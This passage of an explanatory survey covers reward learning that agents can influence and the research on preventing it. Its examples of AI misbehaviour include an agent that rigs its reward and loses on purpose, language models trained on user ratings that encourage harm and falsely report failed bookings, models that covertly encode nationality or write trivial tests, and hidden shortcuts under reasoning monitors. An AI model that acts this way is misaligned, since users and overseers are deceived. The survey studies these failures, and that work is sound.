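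The negative weights show how artificial the new process is. When both parents recommend banking, the supposedly right reward function rewards the child for being a bad doctor, which neither parent suggested. The assignment is also not unique. Armstrong and colleagues note that $2R_B$ when both say "banker", $2R_D$ when both say "doctor" and zero when they disagree would work equally well. With that assignment, a child whose parents disagree has no reason to prefer any career.

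*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an equivalent process without negative weights. A ghost has a fixed opinion about the child's career. It waits for the child to choose a parent, then possesses that parent and answers. The child still hears "banker" half the time from either parent, and since it can ask only once, it cannot tell the ghost from two independent parents. But the ghost's opinion is a fact that the child learns and cannot alter. The ghost's process also remains unbiased if the child gets more information, because a page from the ghost's diary would change the odds equally for both parents. With independent parents, a page from the mother's diary would change the odds only for her.

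### Why the theorem doesn't protect the chess agent

If two processes have the same average reward function after every history, they give every policy the same value and so have the same best policy. The chess agent therefore acts the same way under the uninfluenceable process as under its original one.

Adding a ghost to the chess game shows this. Suppose there is a fixed fact about which colour ought to win, with each colour equally likely, and the ghost controls the coin. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails when it swaps them. If black ought to win, the coin does the opposite. The coin still looks fair whatever the agent does. The agent's reward function is now always the one for the colour that ought to win. The agent can discover which colour that is but can't change it, so its learning is uninfluenceable. But if the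 agent makes the swap, the coin assigns it the colour that ought to lose. It then gets its reward by losing, which is easy, so it makes the swap and loses on purpose, as before.

The designers know that no ghost controls their coin, but the theorem relies on environments like this one even though they are impossible. In one of the paper's examples, most of the environments are impossible. Both parents write down their answers, the child chooses one parent, and then it sees both answers. The chosen parent's answer determines the correct reward function. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor", the correct function is $R_B$ if the child chose its mother and $R_D$ if it chose its father. No assignment of one function to each of the four possible worlds can reproduce this. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add twelve impossible worlds, in which choosing a parent changes what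 the parents have already written. When all 16 worlds are equally likely, the effects of the impossible ones cancel out and every observation has the correct probability.

So an unbiased process can be described as learning a fixed fact, but that fact may exist only in worlds nobody believes are real. A designer who wants the chess agent to play properly has to change what the agent learns about.

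### Learning what a default policy would have taught

Counterfactual learning makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the reward function that it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy $\pi_0$, whatever it actually does. For each environment $\mu$, the designers take every history that $\pi_0$ could lead to and average what the original learning rule would conclude from each:

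$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n).$$

This gives each environment one fixed set of probabilities, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. The agent then acts however it chooses, updates its beliefs about which environment it is in, and calculates its reward posterior as $\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$. Its actions affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but they don't appear in $P(R\mid\mu)$. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same construction to a single event when their concert robot considers who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID.

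Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a third version of their envelope example. The agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the other message would have been.

The chess agent's default policy can be to play without swapping the reward functions. In a world where the coin lands heads, $R_W$ is then the right function even if the agent makes the swap, so it plays white to win. The child's default could be to ask its mother, which makes her answer the right one even if the child asks its father. The default can also be random. If the child's default is to ask either parent with equal probability, then in a world where they disagree the formula gives each career a probability of one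 half, and the child would have to learn both answers to know this.

Everitt and colleagues apply counterfactual learning to their gridworld of rocks and diamonds. Under the default policy, the agent goes to the user, who corrects the reward function, and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by stepping on the tiles that change its actual reward function.

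### The gridworld tests

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual learning in the four-by-three career gridworld. A standard agent used the original rule, under which the answer of the first parent it asks determines the right reward function. A counterfactual agent used the same rule with a default policy of moving east three times. That policy reaches the mother on the second move and hits a wall on the third, which ends the episode, so for this agent the right reward function is always the one the mother would name.

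Both agents learned by Q-learning under four priors over the parents' answers. An agent's state combined its position with its belief, which was either certain of "banker", certain of "doctor", or evenly divided, giving 36 states. The agents explored at a rate of 0.1 during training, and each episode lasted at most ten steps. The table gives the values of the best policies, with the standard agent's policy scored both by the reward function it learns and by the one the mother would name.

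| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by the function it learns | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", half each | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows the standard agent's learning is biased, so it walks pointlessly to the mother in the first and avoids asking in the second. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in the first, which saves four turns, and straight to the stethoscope in the second.

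The third row tests influence without bias. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker", so the standard agent asks its father, who is nearer. It fetches what he recommends in three turns, for 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor". Asking the mother would take five turns. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object by the mother's answer and scores $-0.3$. Its average falls to 2.45, so it scores 2.55 less on average than if it had asked her, to save 0.2 in walking. A bias penalty would not change this behaviour. Both agents were slow to learn their best policies under this prior.

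When the parents always agree, the two rules are the same. Both agents learn to ask the father and then follow his advice.

These comparisons depend on the mother's answer being correct, which it is by definition in this experiment. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent in the third row would really earn its 5.2. The counterfactual agent would still walk to the mother and follow her advice, scoring $-0.5$ whenever the parents disagreed and 2.25 on average. The experiment therefore shows that an agent with an unbiased process can use a source other than the one its designers intended. It also shows that counterfactual learning prevents this, but not that the designers chose the right parent.

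The tests also leave out the hardest part of the method, which is working out how a person would have behaved in a situation that didn't happen. The researchers knew the default policy would end with the mother's answer, so they could reduce the counterfactual to a simple rule.

### Choosing the default policy

Whether counterfactual learning helps the household robot depends on the default policy. The table gives the value of each action under three defaults, assuming as before that the plain question reveals what owners want and that the robot knows how owners respond to both questions.

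| What the robot actually does first | Default: do nothing | Default: ask the plain question | Default: ask the leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 9.0 |
| Asks the plain question | 4.9 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Asks the leading question | 4.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 5 | 5 | 9.0 |
| Sets the switch by a coin toss | 5 | 5 | 9.0 |

If the default is the plain question, the robot asks it and gains nothing extra from the switch or the coin. If the default is the leading question, the robot treats 90 of every 100 owners as wanting dinner before it acts. It can simply cook for everybody, which is worth 9.0 by its own calculation but 5 by what owners want. The robot can no longer influence its learning, but the designers have built the manipulation into the definition of the right answer.

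Doing nothing fails as a default for the household robot, though it seems the most neutral choice. Under the robot's learning rule, its posterior for "cook" stays at one half unless it asks or touches the switch. The counterfactual posterior is therefore always one half, so the robot cooks and never asks. Doing nothing works as a default for the envelope because somebody would write a message without being prompted. For it to work for the robot, owners would have to leave notes.

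Armstrong suggested a pure learning agent as a default. It might learn more than an inactive one, but it could be dangerous if it really acted without constraints. As a default it never acts, but the reward still depends on what people would say to it. For example, if the pure learning agent would keep the robot's owner awake all night with questions, the robot would pursue whatever the exhausted owner would have said by morning.

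The choice matters less for some wishes than for others. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader distinguished *narrow* values, such as having a nice time now and staying in control of one's AI systems, from *ambitious* values about how the universe should be in the long run. The reader thought people don't yet have ambitious values in enough detail for an agent to find them, because they would form only through long reflection. Another objected that such values are already implicit in the procedure the brain carries out, and asked why anyone should otherwise care about the result of reflection. Armstrong replied that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning depends much more on the details. For example, an owner who is hungry tonight would ask for dinner under most sensible defaults, but their wishes for the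 next fifty years could depend on who raised the subject and how.

### Estimating what would have happened

Once the designers have chosen a default, the agent still has to estimate what that default would have led to. Everitt and colleagues consider this easier in one respect than learning a person's true reward directly, as in CIRL, because the designers don't have to specify how people's statements relate to that reward. A counterfactual learner only has to predict which reward function people would install or name, and it can observe people doing this. It can learn to predict this from those observations if the process behind people's choices is stable and works the same way in the actual and counterfactual situations.

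That condition limits what the household robot can learn from its own experience. If it has asked only leading questions, it has no record of how owners answer the plain question. The condition also becomes harder to meet over time. After a year of dinners cooked by the robot, the owner may have forgotten how to cook, and the robot would have to estimate the wishes of an owner who had never had its help. Everitt and colleagues add that both kinds of uninfluenceable learning can require a lot of computation.

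Counterfactual learning also leaves the agent a reason to seek information, which is usually welcome because it leads the household robot to ask the plain question. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could also interrogate people forcefully to find out what they want. If the owner won't answer, the robot may gain by searching the owner's letters or refusing to leave the room. These actions cannot change which answer is right, but they can reveal it sooner, and the agent's learning process does not discourage them.

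The designers also have to define the terms in the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the learning process is "asking a parent", somebody has to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. This is an instance of the *symbol grounding problem*, the difficulty of connecting a program's symbols to the things they stand for. Under a loose definition, the leading question could still count as asking, or the infant's answer could count as the owner's.

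### Corrections while the agent is running

Designers may want to fix such mistakes after switching the agent on, but Armstrong and colleagues expect this would almost certainly make the learning biased. The agent could gain by encouraging some modifications and discouraging others. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance.

Designers could also apply the counterfactual to the modifications, so that the agent follows only those that people would have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may then ignore a real update because nobody would have made it under that policy. Suppose the household robot ruins a wooden table with bleach, and its owner changes the reward function to penalise bleach. Under the default policy, the robot would only have asked a question, so the table would have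 survived and the owner would never have thought to penalise bleach. The robot therefore disregards the change and keeps using bleach.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses a counterfactual that does allow such corrections. As in Holtman's earlier safety layer, people can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. An unprotected agent that makes ten paperclips per step could instead upload a function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$, so even a 1% chance of overpowering the people who guard the terminal would make a fight worthwhile. Holtman's agent plans in an imagined world where its current reward function applies forever, whatever the terminal later sends. Uploading a new function brings no reward in that world, so the agent keeps making paperclips. In the real world, it adopts a new function as soon as one arrives and replans.

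The agent behaves as it would with the safety layer's compensatory rewards, but the diagrams of the imagined world make the missing incentive easier to see. The agent might still take the terminal apart for scrap, so Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap and spare parts closer by. A household robot built this way would stop using bleach when its owner told it to, but, as with the safety layer, it would have no reason to ask about the table first.

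## Penalising influence on people in recommender systems and language models

Recommender systems and language models learn from people whom they also influence, but few of them hold a reward posterior. A recommender predicts what each person will click on, and training a language model on ratings makes highly rated answers more likely. Most of their designers therefore have no expected posterior to protect from bias. Researchers have instead measured changes in people's preferences, beliefs or ratings.

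A recommender can change what its users want, and such a change is harder to judge than a shift in a posterior. The household robot's owner wants the same thing all evening, and the leading question changes only what the robot learns. Someone who has come to love conspiracy videos clicks on them sincerely, so a system that learns from those clicks correctly infers their current tastes. The designers still have to decide whether the change in tastes was acceptable and what baseline to compare it with.

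### Predicting a shift before it happens

A recommender that maximises clicks over months can get more of them by making people's tastes easier to satisfy, for instance by shifting them towards tastes for which more material exists. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers predict such shifts before deploying a new recommender, and train it to avoid shifts they have no reason to trust.

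In their model, a user's preferences at step $t$ are a list of numbers $u_t$, and each item is a list $x_t$ of the same length. The user's engagement with an item is $x_t^\top u_t$, which is large when the item suits their taste. The recommender shows a short list of items and the user picks one. Nobody can observe $u_t$, so the method assumes a known choice rule in which the probability of picking an item grows exponentially with engagement, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.

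The designers train a neural network on records of what past recommenders showed and what users picked. The network outputs probabilities for a user's next preferences, and the choice rule turns these into a prediction of the next pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the records. To test a new recommender, the designers give the network a user's history, let the recommender choose a list, and draw a simulated pick. They add that pick to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of how the user's preferences would change.

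Carroll and colleagues did not try to list every harmful shift. They named two "safe" courses that preferences could take and measured the distance from each. In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, they change as they would have if the user had seen random items, which serves as the default policy. The distance is

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

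where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new recommender. It measures how much better those items suit the user's new preferences than they would have suited the safe ones. The recommender then maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[x_t^\top u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big],$$

with $u_0$ for the initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those under random recommendations. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance from ordinary engagement.

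Equal weights may not be enough, for the same reason that a bias penalty must be multiplied by a large enough number. Suppose the owner of a household robot wants tidying, worth 1, and would still want it without the robot's influence. The robot can persuade the owner to love home-cooked dinners, after which cooking is worth 10 by the new taste but nothing by the two safe tastes, which are the original one and the one the owner would have had without the robot. Persuasion then scores $10+0+0=10$ and tidying scores $1+1+1=3$. If the two safe tastes had the same weight, that weight would have to exceed 4.5 for the robot to choose tidying.

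Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting their tastes there. Users also tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The table gives average totals over ten-step episodes for recommenders that learned by interacting with these users directly. A myopic recommender considers only the next pick, while a long-term one plans ahead.

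| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because they were trained on that sum.

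A real company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with a learned model of its users. A long-term penalised recommender trained that way still scored 15.52 with the true simulated users. The learned model ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but it was much less reliable about the unpenalised one, where a warning mattered most. It underestimated that recommender's harm, estimating a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and $+1.48$ instead of $-1.83$ by the random-items reference.

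The study used simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues say that they set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Their definition of safe shifts is also deliberately cautious. A recommender that introduced someone to opera and then gained engagement from their new interest would be penalised just as if it had introduced them to conspiracy theories.

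### Removing the motive and leaving the side effects

A penalty on shifts requires somebody to specify how bad each shift is. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to avoid this by removing the agent's reason to cause a shift. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example.

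Their agent compares each action with a default action. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate part of the world as it would be after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the same part after the default. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of $U(a,Z_a)$, whereas theirs maximises that of $U(a,Z_{\bar a})$. It calculates its reward as if the delicate part had followed its default course while the rest of the world responded to the action. It is therefore rewarded only for effects that don't pass through people's beliefs or preferences. Farquhar and colleagues present uninfluenceable reward learning as a special case, in which the delicate part is the process that determines the reward function.

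In the first test, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets 10. The new agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds it blocked, and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. So the agent adapts to a change that has already happened but has no reason to cause one.

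They then tried the method on an existing simulation of article recommendations, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Satisfied users came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to earn loyalty. They estimated the default course of preferences in three ways: simulating random recommendations, assuming a simple rule of drift, and freezing preferences at their starting values. In 100 runs, each version slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. In this simulation, accurate recommendations strengthen existing tastes whatever the recommender's incentives, and even random ones caused some drift.

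Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They add that earlier methods, including uninfluenceable learning, rely on the same unstated condition. Suppose the articles somebody finds most interesting also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change their politics would still show them those articles. The penalty on induced shifts can discourage this, because it depends on how far preferences have moved, regardless of why.

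Estimating the default course is also difficult. When an agent acts over several steps, experiments alone cannot generally show what effect an action would have if one of its causal routes were removed. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about what would otherwise have happened to the same person.

### Which preferences should count

Both 2022 methods rely on the preferences people would have had without the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) classed them together as one of eight possible objectives and found a weakness in each of the eight.

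The paper's model adds a person's changing state of mind, $\theta$, to the usual description of an agent and its environment. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another. The paper assumes that the agent knows all these functions and exactly how its actions affect the person's state of mind, so none of its results are due to uncertainty.

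In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first exposure is worth $-100$ by Bob's original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth $+100$ to him. If the system maximises the sum of these values, using Bob's preferences at each step, it will convert him in any episode longer than two steps. Whatever the episode's length, only the converted Bob would want this, so no plan is best by both sets of preferences.

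| Objective | Whose verdict counts at each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Rewards moving people to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Can still encourage unwanted influence, and gives up on improving people's preferences |
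| Constrained real-time reward | The current person, if their preferences change exactly as they would have without the system | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current person, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers pick as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state of mind the person could reach must find the outcome at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

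An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the weakness of the natural shifts objective most clearly. Derek longs to be a poet but won't become one without encouragement, and he would hate it if he did. Without the assistant, he would go on longing to write poetry. An assistant that serves these natural preferences therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his new preferences give this a reward of $-10$ a step. The objective gives the assistant no incentive to change his preferences, but they change as a side effect of making him a poet, which his old preferences favour.

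The last objective in the table is the paper's own. It chooses a plan that satisfies its condition and that no other such plan improves on for every state of mind. This protects both versions of Bob, but the only plan that satisfies the condition is to leave him alone. Tutoring programs and therapy chatbots are meant to change people, so they would lose most of their value under a rule that falls back on inaction.

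Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics alone may be unable to identify the right answer. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercises that a patient hates at first and later values, our judgement reverses even though every number can stay the same. A formula that depends only on those numbers would give the same answer in both cases.

Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But the result limits what a better penalty could do, because even with perfect forecasts of every preference shift, the designers would still have to decide which shifts are legitimate.

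### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up ratings from users for free, and these ratings reflect what keeps people coming back. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model, who rated its replies. The researchers then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeated the conversations and training until the ratings stopped improving, using 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

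| Setting | Prompts | Steps per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | 1 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who rated this well |
| Booking a ticket | 12,800 | 2 | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice about a risky act | 25,600 | 2 | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
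| Politics | 12,800 | 1 | Agree strongly with users, however extreme their views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Only some of it is the kind of influence a preference-shift penalty would measure. In the therapy and politics settings, users already held the wish or opinion, and the model got a good rating by endorsing it. In the booking setting, the model gave users a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to the theory, because the model steered users towards an act that would raise their later ratings.

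Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The prompts described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description.

A penalty on the average shift across all users would hardly register this. If the model turned a bad rating into a good one for 2% of users, the overall share of good ratings would rise by only two percentage points. Separate forecasts for each user, as in the 2022 recommender study, could reveal the problem, but only if they were accurate for this small minority. Public tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem in the 2% case, where the trained model scored no worse than the original.

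The researchers first tried to reduce the harm by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the public tests. They then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

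When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though training had not involved written reasoning. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The same harms appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model. The ratings are weaker evidence because they came from language models instructed how to react. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the risky act always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They reply that a company with millions of users needs only a few who react this way for the harms to appear, and they cite a concurrent study in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real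 raters about whether an answer was correct.

### Training on one step at a time

An agent cannot learn a plan that takes several steps to produce a benefit if training rewards each step separately. The 2024 paper on changing preferences finds that a longer planning horizon can encourage or discourage influence. It makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to make up for reward lost early on, as in Bob's case. But it also makes the agent take later losses into account. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

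Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined a short horizon with advice from an overseer who looks further ahead. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later. MONA replaces the later earnings with the overseer's judgement, so that at each step the agent maximises

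$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. MONA involves no penalty and doesn't require anyone to recognise bad behaviour.

For the household robot, asking is one step and doing the job is the next. Suppose the overseer gives 0.5 for the plain question, the value of honest information, and nothing for the leading question or for setting the switch. Subtracting 0.1 for asking, the robot gets 0.4 in the first step for the plain question, $-0.1$ for the leading one and 0 for the switch, so it asks the plain question. If the overseer couldn't tell the two questions apart and gave both 0.5, the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

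In the closest of the three experiments to this example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers graded with the model's own tests. In the first step, the model earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward on its own tests and did better on the held-back ones. Both versions had the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether easier grading in the second step counted in favour of the tests written in the first.

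In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced this model's performance. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

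The third was a gridworld in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera then detected the box and ended the episode. An agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both, whereas a MONA agent pushed in only one. The MONA agent's approval came from a plan the researchers knew to be good. When they added random errors to this approval, they could still find a horizon at which the agent did the job without cheating.

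The benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy. The household robot would behave similarly if the overseer based approval of each first step on the reward that followed it in earlier episodes. The leading question would again be worth 9.0 and the switch 10, compared with 5.4 for the plain question.

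MONA also doesn't address influence that increases reward within one step. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, and the therapy and politics conversations in the study of user ratings each lasted a single step. The agent also still has an incentive to impress the overseer when the overseer gives approval, for example by making a leading question look fair.

The method may also reduce performance, because the agent learns only plans whose merits the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. For the systems of 2025, they recommended closer monitoring as a first response, rather than MONA, because those systems could still do only limited harm. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

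### When a penalty removes only the visible sign

Monitoring can fail if it becomes part of the training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task, and how often it mentioned them.

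During training, the model's use of terms associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. But features suggesting shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less.

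The loan experiment is a less clear case. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, and the model used nationality without mentioning it. However, the researchers once reversed the sign of this penalty by mistake, so that mentions earned a reward, and the model still did not mention nationality. They think it already tended not to mention it before training.

The pressure in Google's training run acted on the model's written reasoning and had nothing to do with influence over a learned reward, so it was not a bias penalty. It offers a limited lesson for bias penalties, about how designers measure influence. Suppose the designers recognised leading questions by their wording and penalised the household robot for phrases such as "a nice dinner". The robot could start frying onions and then ask, in neutral words, what its owner would like it to do. A penalty on the expected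 change in the owner's answer would still apply, but only if the designers could predict how the smell of onions affects people.
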